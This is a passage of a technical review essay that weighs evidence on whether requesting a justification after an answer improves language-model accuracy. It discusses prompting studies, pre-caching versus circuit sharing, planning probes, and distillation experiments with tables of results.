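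Sin and colleagues give no error bars for the prompting results. Setting the models to pick the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but the results still depend on which questions the test contains. On GPQA, the justification prompt beat the confidence prompt by 18 correct answers out of 1,335 (445 from each of three models). Suppose 200 answers were right under only one of the two prompts. If each was equally likely to favor either prompt, a difference of about 14 (the square root of 200) would be typical by chance. The GPQA comparison is therefore weak evidence that a justification is better than a confidence statement.

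The broader result is harder to attribute to chance. On MMLU-Pro, the same three models gave about 330 more correct answers out of 9,000 with the justification prompt than with the direct one. Gains in 99 of 117 settings would also be extremely unlikely if the prompts were equally good, even allowing for the dependence between settings that share a model or questions. Adding the four words has an effect, but its size and cause are in doubt.

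### Did the models really answer first?

A model told to answer immediately might still reason first, so the justification prompt could help in the ordinary way, by increasing the reasoning before the answer. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running language models cheaply, reports lengthy reasoning in several recent models given contest-style math problems. One of them, Qwen3 Instruct, wrote thousands of tokens of hesitations and partial attempts, although it is sold as a model that does not reason at length.

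Sin and colleagues found that in each of 90 settings, at least 99.6% of responses gave the answer before the justification and in a form their software could read. The median number of tokens up to and including the answer was 10.5 under the direct prompt and 10.9 under the prompt that asked for a justification. Llama-3.3 (70B) took roughly 0.07 seconds longer when asked to justify, which is about three tokens at its speed of 45 tokens a second. That is enough for a few introductory words but hardly for a line of working. Unreadable answers and hidden reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain the gains in those settings.

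The check apparently covered only the ten open models, not the three commercial ones, since ten models on nine benchmarks make 90 settings. This matters most for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gain of 9.73 points on BIG-Bench Hard is the largest in the table outside GPQA.

### School mathematics and worked examples

The effect almost disappears on GSM8K. Averaged over all 13 models, asking for a justification raised accuracy by about 0.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.31 points, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 0.37 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.99. In 2022, Wei and colleagues also found almost no effect on this benchmark when they used worked examples with the reasoning after the answer.

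Sin and colleagues attribute the small gains on GSM8K to models already doing well there without reasoning, having seen many similar problems in training. This is hard to accept given their results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 48.90% with the direct prompt and 49.89% with the request to justify. With its built-in reasoning on at a low setting, it scored 95.04% with the direct prompt, so it had room to improve by far more than the one point or so it gained from the request.

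A more likely reason is that these problems take several steps. A request to explain doesn't give the model more layers, or more tokens in which to store intermediate results, before it has to give a number. The request could still help when the model's first pass already contains most of what it needs and the difficulty is choosing between plausible options. That would fit the larger gains on GPQA, but it fits less well with the slight improvement most models also showed on the contest problems.

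Another study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), gave four models worked examples that either contained only answers or followed each answer with an explanation. The three tasks were questions about short invented texts, such as "Who hangs out with a student?"; questions about pairs of encyclopedia paragraphs with misleading paragraphs mixed in; and e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with written explanations. Adding explanations raised accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of model and task and lowered it in seven. The largest rise was 9.1 points, for text-davinci-002 on the invented texts, and the largest fall was 6.4 points, for the model OPT on the encyclopedia questions.

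These older experiments varied something different from what Sin and colleagues varied. An example with an explanation signals that the model should explain its own answer, but it also contains information about how to solve the task and makes the prompt much longer. Any of these could raise or lower accuracy. An instruction such as "and justify your answer" contains no information about the task, so a gain from it is easier to interpret.

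### Changing the order

Several other studies asked for reasons in every prompt and changed only whether they came before or after the answer. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) did this by having GPT-4 grade 25 sets of dialogues. The average score was 5.34 when GPT-4 wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The gap shrank when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt. This comparison changes the text before the score, whereas Sin and colleagues changed the request and kept the text before the answer almost the same.

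Models sometimes do better when they answer before explaining. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks the correct statement about an image. Putting the answer before the justification cut the contest's error measure from 0.092 to 0.050 for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 0.142 to 0.082 for one with 3 billion. In a related version of the system, 3.2% of the reasoning-first outputs ran out of space before giving an answer, but excluding these barely changed the result. The system's developers put the answer first so that the model's reasoning about a wrong statement could not sway its choice.

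*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports something similar for grading. The model OLMo2 agreed more closely with human raters when it gave the score before the explanation. This order also shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, since the researchers needed only the scores.

These two results show that writing the reasoning first can make these models' answers worse. They are not further evidence that expecting to explain helps, because both orders include a request to explain. Measuring the effect of that request requires a comparison with a prompt that asks only for the answer.

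Telling a model what will happen after it answers can also make the answer worse. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models had to judge how far to trust reports from another party. Telling them in the prompt that they would be scored on accuracy, without giving them evidence about whether earlier reports had been true, made their results worse in most cases. Being scored is not the same as having to explain, but the result is a reason to doubt that mentioning accountability always makes a model more careful.

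### A benefit of explaining, or a cost of answering curtly?

Both main studies compare a prompt that asks for an explanation with one that restricts the model to a bare answer. Their results could therefore mean that asking for an explanation improves the answer, or that the restriction makes it worse.

Chiang and Lee also tried a third prompt, in which they asked a plain question, such as how coherent the summary was on a given scale, and neither demanded nor ruled out an explanation. ChatGPT mostly replied with a single number, as it did under "score only", yet its ratings agreed better with people's for seven of the eight qualities. Averaged over all eight, r was 0.39 with "score only", 0.49 with the plain question and 0.52 with a rating followed by an explanation. About three quarters of the improvement came from dropping the words "score only". For four of the eight qualities, ChatGPT's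 ratings agreed better with people's under the plain question than under the request to explain.

Chiang and Lee infer that what a model is allowed to write matters more than what it writes. Their plain question also differed from the "score only" prompt in its phrasing, so the restriction may not explain the whole effect. Still, their data support the view that prompt wording has a large effect and that asking for an explanation adds only a modest one. They tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the advantage of asking for an explanation over a "score only" baseline held at other sampling temperatures and with different introductions to the prompt.

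Both prompts in the experiments by Sin and colleagues contain the words "State the final answer immediately", but the effect of those words may depend on what follows them. This is clearest in additional runs with the models' built-in reasoning switched on. Qwen3 (8B) scored 23.51% on the AMC 8 problems with the direct prompt and 91.79% with the request to justify. Under the direct prompt, its reasoning section was empty on 78% of these problems. The word "immediately" had evidently suppressed the model's reasoning as well, and adding "and justify your answer" restored it.

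In those runs, the request changed the answers by changing the text that came before them. When the three commercial models could reason a little first, they also improved on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 4.26 points, compared with about 2.3 points when they could not. More reasoning before the answer may account for some of that difference. But Qwen3.5 (27B) fell from 54.22% to 41.96% on the November HMMT problems.

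With built-in reasoning switched off, the request to explain cannot work by making the model reason before it answers, at least in the settings where the answer demonstrably came first. But the direct prompt could still lower accuracy in another way, such as by making the model's replies resemble the offhand answers in its training data. To test whether the direct prompt hurts accuracy or the request to explain helps it, one could add prompts that ask for a short answer in different words, such as "Begin your reply with the answer", and leave open what comes next. If accuracy under those prompts matched the justification prompt, the gain would be due to dropping a harmful instruction. If it stayed at the level of the direct prompt, there would be much stronger evidence that having to explain improves the answer.

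## Whether a model prepares its explanation before it answers

Sin and colleagues attributed the gains from asking for a justification to pre-caching. On their account, a model asked to justify its answer computes part of the justification before it answers, and this computation improves the answer. This is consistent with the masking argument, because anything the model computes in advance for the justification is already among its activations when it produces the answer.

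Preparing an explanation could affect a one-token answer only if it happens at or before the prompt's last token. The model computes the answer's probabilities at that token, so anything it computes on the answer token itself comes too late.

Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term "pre-caching", use it for computing features that are irrelevant to the next token but likely to help with later ones. (A feature is a piece of information that the activations carry, usually as a direction in them.) Computing features irrelevant to the answer cannot improve it, and might take up capacity that the answer needs. Preparing the explanation could improve the answer only if the same computation helped with both. Searching for a factor of 10733, for example, would help a model both say whether the number is prime and explain why.

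Wu and colleagues call the rival account breadcrumbs. In this account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later, so later positions use them even though nothing in training encouraged the model to prepare them. If breadcrumbs were the full explanation, a model would do no extra work before answering to prepare its explanation, and asking it to justify its answer would have to improve the answer in some other way.

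### How later words train earlier positions

Wu and colleagues use the gradient to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token would prepare for later ones.

1. Let ℓ(j) be the error at position j, where the model predicts token j + 1. Training lowers the sum of these errors over the whole text.
2. The model uses the same weights, θ, at every position. To keep track of where they act, imagine that each position has its own copy, θ(1), θ(2) and so on. Because of the causal mask, ℓ(j) depends only on the copies θ(1) to θ(j).
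3. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for all the copies:

gradient = Σ over i, Σ over j ≥ i, of ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i)

4. The terms with j = i adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues call these the off-diagonal terms, because they lie off the diagonal when one writes all the terms in a grid.
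5. If h(i) stands for the activations at position i, each off-diagonal term is a product:

∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i) = ∂ℓ(j)/∂h(i) × ∂h(i)/∂θ(i)

The first factor can be nonzero only because position j receives information from position i through attention, directly or through positions in between. In training, the gradient flows backward through the same connections that carry information forward when the model runs.

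Suppose a training text contains a question that ends at position n, a one-token answer and a 40-token explanation. One term in the gradient adjusts the computation at position n to make the answer more likely, and another 40 adjust it to make the explanation more likely. Those 40 terms may still add up to very little if the explanation hardly depends on what the model stored at position n.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

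In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient in a way that singles out one set of activations, at position i after layer k. They use a stop-gradient, which treats those activations as constants so that no training signal can pass through them. Let L(j) be the loss at position j, and L*(j) the same loss with the signal blocked in this way. The three parts are:

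direct = ∇L(i) − ∇L*(i)

pre-cached = Σ over j > i of [∇L(j) − ∇L*(j)]

shared = Σ over all j of ∇L*(j)

The three lines add up to the full gradient because the blocked terms cancel, so the split is exact. The direct part trains the chosen activations to help predict the next token, and the pre-cached part trains them to help predict later tokens. The shared part does not pass through these activations, but it still changes them because every position uses the same weights. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

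A model might learn to test small divisors because doing so helps it predict the factors in written explanations. The same weights run at the position that produces the answer, so the model may test divisors there too, even if no training signal ever reached that position from a later one. Finding material for an explanation in the activations at that position would therefore not prove that the model had pre-cached it.

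### Training a model without the later signal

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal gradient terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read from earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation at one position to reduce the loss at another. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, and a small gap is evidence for breadcrumbs over pre-caching.

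The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. At each step, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer transformer can do this if every position computes the sine for its own number in the first layer, so that a later position only has to add up ten stored values. The position that computes a sine doesn't use it, and with p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will use it either.

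The model learned to compute the sine anyway. With ordinary training and p = 0.01, the loss (divided by p to make the settings comparable) was 0.096. With myopic training it was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero. In the ordinary model, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number from the activations after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relation. Transformers can evidently learn to pre-cache even when the result is rarely needed, but Wu and colleagues designed this task so that it could not be solved any other way.

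The results on ordinary language were much weaker. The researchers trained models with the design of OpenAI's 124-million-weight GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier activations had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of using them. Preparing for later tokens also did little to worsen the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Another model, trained only to predict the next token and given the ordinary model's activations for earlier positions, had a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

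Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gap grew with size, and the researchers no longer considered it negligible at 2.8 billion weights. If that trend continues, the far larger models now in use may pre-cache a good deal. However, the texts were again only 64 tokens long, so these experiments could not have detected much preparation for a long justification. The Pythia models had also already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to unlearn any pre-caching they had acquired.

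Model size is evidently not the only factor. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, and the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is far wider than the one for GPT-2. The stories may require more preparation than web passages, but the two groups also blocked the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues let errors at later positions train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after that step, so errors at the later positions that use those keys and values could not train the weights. Some of the wider gap may therefore come from worse attention rather than a lack of preparation.

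### Which features does the later signal produce?

Rofin and colleagues also traced individual features to the parts of the gradient that produced them. In one toy task, a model sees a run of random tokens and must then repeat the token that most often followed "A". Its first layer has to mark every token that comes right after an "A" so that its second layer can find those tokens later. Marking them doesn't help predict the next random token, and models with myopic training never learned the task.

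Rofin and colleagues next studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They trained the model twice with the same data and random seed, and in the second run measured how far each part of the gradient moved the board features towards their final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions, with higher numbers meaning larger contributions.

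| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that were irrelevant to the next move, the direct signal contributed nothing measurable, pre-caching contributed a little, and circuit sharing probably contributed more. In the models trained on children's stories, simple syntax such as parts of speech came mainly from the direct signal, while pre-caching helped with a broader property, how far into the story a token was.

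Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in the predictions at later positions / change in the prediction of the next token

They show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence close to the final weights, but not throughout training. Features with very high or very low Q often concerned computer code or the formal structure of a text. Code probably requires preparation because an opening bracket matters until the matching bracket closes it.

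To test whether the features with high Q are the ones that reveal upcoming words, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map from the activations at one position to tokens up to five places further on, and checked which features it relied on. The map's reliance on a feature correlated negatively with the feature's Q at every distance. Pre-cached features contributed less to the map's predictions than direct ones did, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

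That is a correlation across the features of one small model, and a pre-cached feature could shape later text without identifying any particular word. Still, it suggests that if a probe at the answer could predict the first words of the justification, this would more likely be because the same information helped to choose the answer than because the model had prepared its justification in advance.

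### How far ahead the information reaches

A justification usually runs to dozens of tokens or more, but in ordinary text, information about upcoming words fades much sooner. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on general text to predict the token a model would write several places later. In all three models tested, the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies.

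How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a small model's activations on the prompt reveal about its activations when it later chooses each token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this link fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens. On a puzzle that asked for a path through a network of points, it stayed strong for later steps. On short paths, the prompt activations even revealed more about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal. These measurements are also correlational, and the longer paths had only four points to fill in.

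In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for planning on a scale closer to that of an explanation. They trained probes to predict properties of the whole response from the model's activations on the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes could estimate the response's length, the number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response in advance.

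Their results don't establish that, because a probe can predict the length of a solution by detecting the question's difficulty, whether or not the model has planned the solution. Hard mathematics problems usually need more steps than easy ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the general point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* with the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. The model's future output is easy to predict, but it doesn't need to plan.

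They also tested the animal result by intervention. They paired story prompts that led to different animals and, at the last position (position n, where a model would choose an answer), replaced all of one prompt's activations with the other's. The other prompt's animal then appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories for every model tested, and most stories kept their original animal. So the information that the probes could read at the last position mostly did not decide the animal, though the choice may have depended on activations at earlier positions, which the intervention did not change.

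### Planned words

An explanation written after an answer can influence that answer only if the model's preparation for later text changes earlier text. Hanna and Ameisen include this condition in their definition of planning, which requires a representation of a future word to cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a plan to affect the tokens leading up to the planned one.

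The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example, in which the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In a sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for an unrelated word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

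Some other models hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break but make little use of it there. Ma and Rui found that probes could read the rhyme at that point in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. When they replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's lines switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line instead.

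*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the Anthropic result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and did not find it. Injecting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the new line (in 703 of 720 lines for one version of Gemma 2 2B) but showed no sign of affecting the rhyme at the end. Replacing all of that model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger.

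Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. In most, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. That is weaker evidence of a plan, because a model that used that word only when it reached the rhyme would also respond to steering there. To test whether the rest of the second line had adapted to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance.

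Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards a new rhyme and checked whether the words written under steering made that rhyme easier to reach than the original words did. The steered words did not, so the models had planned the rhyme without preparing the rest of the line for it.

The same researchers found clearer backward planning over a shorter distance. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. Qwen3 (14B) usually wrote "an" when the noun required it. Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when a model had got the article wrong. Maar and colleagues got a similar result by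 steering at the question mark in questions with one-noun answers. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun and the article before it.

### From a planned word to a justification

The experiments on "a" and "an" show that preparation for a later word can change an earlier one. This is the effect that Sin and colleagues have in mind, if we treat "an" as the answer and "accountant" as the explanation. But "accountant" comes immediately after "an", and grammar ties the two together. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, and even there most models didn't rely on preparation at the line break.

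No one has shown a model preparing a multi-sentence justification at the point where it chooses an answer, and there is little reason to expect it to prepare one in detail. Many different justifications can follow the same answer, whereas a rhyme has to match a particular sound. The model also runs through all its layers again for every word of the explanation, and it can reread the question and the answer each time. Preparing would help most when a computation won't fit into those later passes, as in the task with the sines.

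A model might still prepare the gist of a justification, such as the fact it will cite. To test this, researchers could take two questions with the same answer but different reasons, and copy the activations at position n from one run into the other while holding the answer fixed. If the justification then cited the other question's reason, the model must have prepared that reason before answering. Preparation need not affect the answer, so researchers would also have to remove the prepared reason and check whether the answer became less accurate. Running both tests with and without the request to justify would show whether the request causes any preparation.

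Even if a model prepares nothing, circuit sharing could still link explanations to answers, including answers that no explanation is going to follow.

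## The view that explanations change answers through training

Training a model on an explanation changes the weights that produce the model's later answers, including answers it never explains, although an explanation cannot change the answer it follows. Researchers test this by training copies of a model on data that differ only in the explanations, then comparing how well the copies answer new questions.

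### Rationales before and after the label

Much of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a small student model learns from text that a larger teacher model wrote. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) used multiple-choice questions from the datasets CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel. They gave a teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer (the label) and had it write a rationale. For example, one QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher's rationale is that bodybuilders are typically stronger. They trained three students on the labels alone, on rationales followed by labels, and on labels followed by rationales.

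The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two columns, the researchers shuffled the words of each rationale before training.

| Student and dataset | Labels only | Rationale before | Rationale after | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CommonsenseQA | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 |
| Phi-1.5, CommonsenseQA | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 |
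| Gemma-2B, CommonsenseQA | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 |
| GPT-2, OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 |
| Phi-1.5, OpenBookQA | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 |
| Gemma-2B, OpenBookQA | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 |
| GPT-2, QuaRel | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 |
| Phi-1.5, QuaRel | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 |
| Gemma-2B, QuaRel | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 |

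Rationales after the label gave the highest score in every row, raising accuracy over labels alone by 8.3 points on average, compared with 5.0 points for rationales before the label. These student models gave the label first, so the improvement must come from their weights. Worked examples in a prompt had no such effect when Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer.

The order probably matters because a student trained to give the rationale before the answer has to rely on its own reasoning, and models this small are bad at reasoning. Larger students might do better with the reasoning first.

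Shuffling the words of an explanation placed after the label lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so most of the gain remained. When the shuffled words came before the label, the student models' accuracy dropped sharply. GPT-2 fell to 34.56% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%.

That collapse is weaker evidence about the value of coherent reasoning than it seems. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. All three students scored below that, probably because they often failed to give any answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this happen in a related experiment, where they replaced a random share of each rationale's words with a mask symbol. Students trained with heavily masked rationales before the label wrote long runs of mask symbols, often until they ran out of space. By 60% masking, they did worse than students trained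 on labels alone. Students trained with the rationale after the label kept some of the gain until more than 60% of the words were masked, then matched the students trained on labels alone.

### Keywords or reasoning?

The shuffling results suggest that the students learned from individual words rather than from the argument. To find out which words, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a prediction. They applied it to a GPT-2 that wrote its rationale before its label. From each rationale, which averaged about 36 tokens, they kept the 15 that contributed most to the label. For the baseball question, the selected words included "strength", "throw" and "faster".

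Training on the label followed by only the automatically selected words worked as well as training on the whole rationale. GPT-2 scored 71.30% on CommonsenseQA with the words in their original order and 71.24% with the words shuffled. Words chosen by paid annotators helped less. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 59.05% with labels alone, 67.06% with the annotators' words and 71.26% with the automatically selected ones.

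The objection that this is keyword supervision, with little to do with explaining, is largely right about what the students needed from the text, since a shuffled list of words contains no argument. But the choice of words mattered. When the researchers used the 15 words closest in meaning to the label, according to an older language tool called Word2Vec, GPT-2 scored 63.81% on CommonsenseQA, barely more than with labels alone. So the gain doesn't come simply from having more tokens to predict, or from seeing words related to the answer.

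The useful words connect the question to the answer. For example, "strength" connects pitching a fast ball to being a bodybuilder, and a model that has learned to predict "strength" here has learned most of what the question requires. That may be why the order of the words hardly matters. In a calculation with several steps, the order carries much more of the information, so shuffling the words might remove most of the benefit. All three datasets test everyday knowledge and simple inferences, so the results don't show whether it would.

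### Training on the justification alone

The students in these experiments also trained on the labels themselves, which makes it harder to isolate what the rationales did. Sin and colleagues, whose prompting experiments found that asking for a justification improves answers, removed the answer from the training loss. If x is the question, y the correct answer and c₁ to c_T the tokens of the justification, the loss is:

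loss = −Σ log p(cᵢ | x, y, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to T

The answer is in the context, but the model is never trained to predict it. Training makes the model better at justifying an answer it has been shown, and any improvement in its own answers is a side effect.

They used about 3,500 mathematics problems with integer answers, after removing any that overlapped with their mathematics benchmarks. Each of their ten open models wrote its own justifications from the question and the correct answer. They then trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them.

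The trained models beat the direct prompt in 82 of 90 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of that advantage came without training, because asking for a justification had already beaten the direct prompt in 75 of the 90. Training raised accuracy over the request alone in 66 of the 90, with an average gain of about 0.8 percentage points (1.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks and 0.4 on the other three). The largest gain was 7.47 points, for Gemma-3 (12B) on the AMC 8 contest problems. On MMLU-Pro, six of the ten models got slightly worse.

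For Mistral-Small (24B), the researchers also varied who wrote the justifications.

| Training text | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request to justify only) | 40.22 | 54.43 | 60.80 |
| A stronger model's justifications | 36.40 | 54.00 | 59.53 |
| The same, reworded by Mistral-Small | 38.43 | 54.03 | 59.50 |
| Mistral-Small's own justifications | 45.17 | 54.53 | 59.94 |

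Training Mistral-Small on a stronger model's justifications made its answers worse on all three benchmarks. Training it on its own justifications improved its GPQA score by 22 questions out of 445 and made little difference on the other two. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from text in its own style. If so, the training may mainly reinforce abilities the model already has, since its own justifications contain little that is new to it except the correct answers.

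Training on the justifications may also have taught the model the answers indirectly. The researchers told the models not to reveal the answer too early, but a proof normally ends with its result. If the justifications ended with the answer, the training loss included it there, although the model being trained could copy it from earlier in the text. Training a comparison model on equally fluent justifications of wrong answers would show how much of the effect depends on the justifications' content.

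### Preparation or shared weights?

Sin and colleagues take the training results as support for pre-caching. Circuit sharing explains them just as well, because learning to write better justifications changes weights that the model also uses to answer.

No study of training on post-answer text has separated these two routes, including the newer ones from ByteDance and Meta. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully worked out the mechanism, but they did examine GPT-2 with a tool that turns each layer's activations into a prediction. They tested questions that GPT-2 got right under all three kinds of training. In 80% of these cases, the model trained with the rationale after the label gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onward. The model trained with the rationale before the label reached that point at layer 39, and the model trained only on labels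 reached it at layer 44. The model trained with the rationale after the label evidently became confident earlier in its computation, but either route could have caused that.

Training with a loss that leaves out the answer allows a clean test. This training doesn't directly teach the model to predict the answer, so any improvement in its answers must come through shared weights or pre-caching. Researchers could train a second copy in the same way, but with a stop-gradient that blocks the justification's gradients from flowing back through the activations on the question. If the second copy's answers improved just as much, shared weights would be enough to explain the improvement. If the improvement disappeared, the evidence for pre-caching would be much stronger.

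### Learning to judge one's own answer

Other researchers train models to assess their answers instead of defending them. In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their reasoning and an answer, then a special marker, then an evaluation of the answer and a prediction of the reward it would receive. In ordinary use, text generation stops at the marker, so the evaluation adds no computation.

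They trained on three losses at once. The first covers the reasoning and the answer in correct examples. The second covers only the evaluation and predicted reward, in examples that GPT-4.1 wrote as a teacher. The third comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward is a sum of three parts, for a correct answer, for a complete format, and for consistency:

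consistency reward = 1 − |predicted reward − true reward|

The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K for three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised examples of reasoning and answers | 60.12 |
| The same, plus supervised evaluations | 63.37 |
| Supervised examples and reinforcement learning together | 64.87 |
| The same, with an evaluation in the output | 65.93 |
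| Full method without the consistency reward | 66.08 |
| Full method without supervised evaluations | 67.02 |
| Full method | 67.93 |

Adding everything after the marker raised accuracy from 64.87% to 67.93%. Teaching from GPT-4.1 cannot account for most of this gain, because accuracy was still 67.02% without the supervised evaluations. The smaller differences are less certain, because with about 1,300 test questions, each model's score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points from chance alone.

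Results on other tasks were mixed. On StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts, the method beat supervised training followed by reinforcement learning by 4.56 points on average. On MathQA, it gained 3.21 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, but the other two models changed by only 0.24 and −0.04 points.

At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, used a similar idea, which they call post-thinking. In their safety experiments, a model with 1.4 billion weights continued a piece of text and then wrote a post-thought, which ended in a verdict on whether the continuation was safe. They trained it with a weighted sum of two losses:

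total loss = loss(continuation) + 5 × loss(post-thought)

The first loss makes the better-rated of two continuations more likely than the worse one. The second teaches the model to reproduce a judge model's reasoning and verdict. On average across five benchmarks, 94.6% of the trained model's continuations were safe, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method without post-thoughts and 76.9% for the original model. Tan and colleagues conclude that learning to write the verdict made the continuation itself safer.

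One of their own ablations suggests otherwise. On a difficult benchmark of unsafe requests, they compared nine versions of the training. The version with no post-thought loss gave a safe continuation 54.5% of the time, against 54.0% for the version they chose. When they averaged over eight samples per prompt, the version without the loss scored highest, at 52.0%. The scores are noisy, but they provide no evidence that the post-thought loss made continuations safer, although it made the model much better at picking out its own safe continuations. The researchers had also changed other parts of the earlier method, such as which continuations the model learned from, and those changes may explain the improvement from 91.1% to 94.6%.

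Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages with post-thoughts. It averaged 45.0% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for a model that had reinforcement learning without post-thoughts. However, each of the three stages also trained the model's ordinary output, while the comparison model had only one stage. The researchers describe this as a comparison of whole systems, not an ablation, so the post-thoughts may account for only part of the difference.

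### When nothing rewards the explanation

Explaining after the answer can also make training less effective. In *Think or Not Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL models on questions about images. One version reasoned and then answered, another answered and then gave a brief reason, and a third only answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

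| Benchmark | Model size | Reasoning first | Reasoning after | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial understanding) | 2B | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 |
| | 7B | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| PuzzleVQA | 2B | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 |
| | 7B | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
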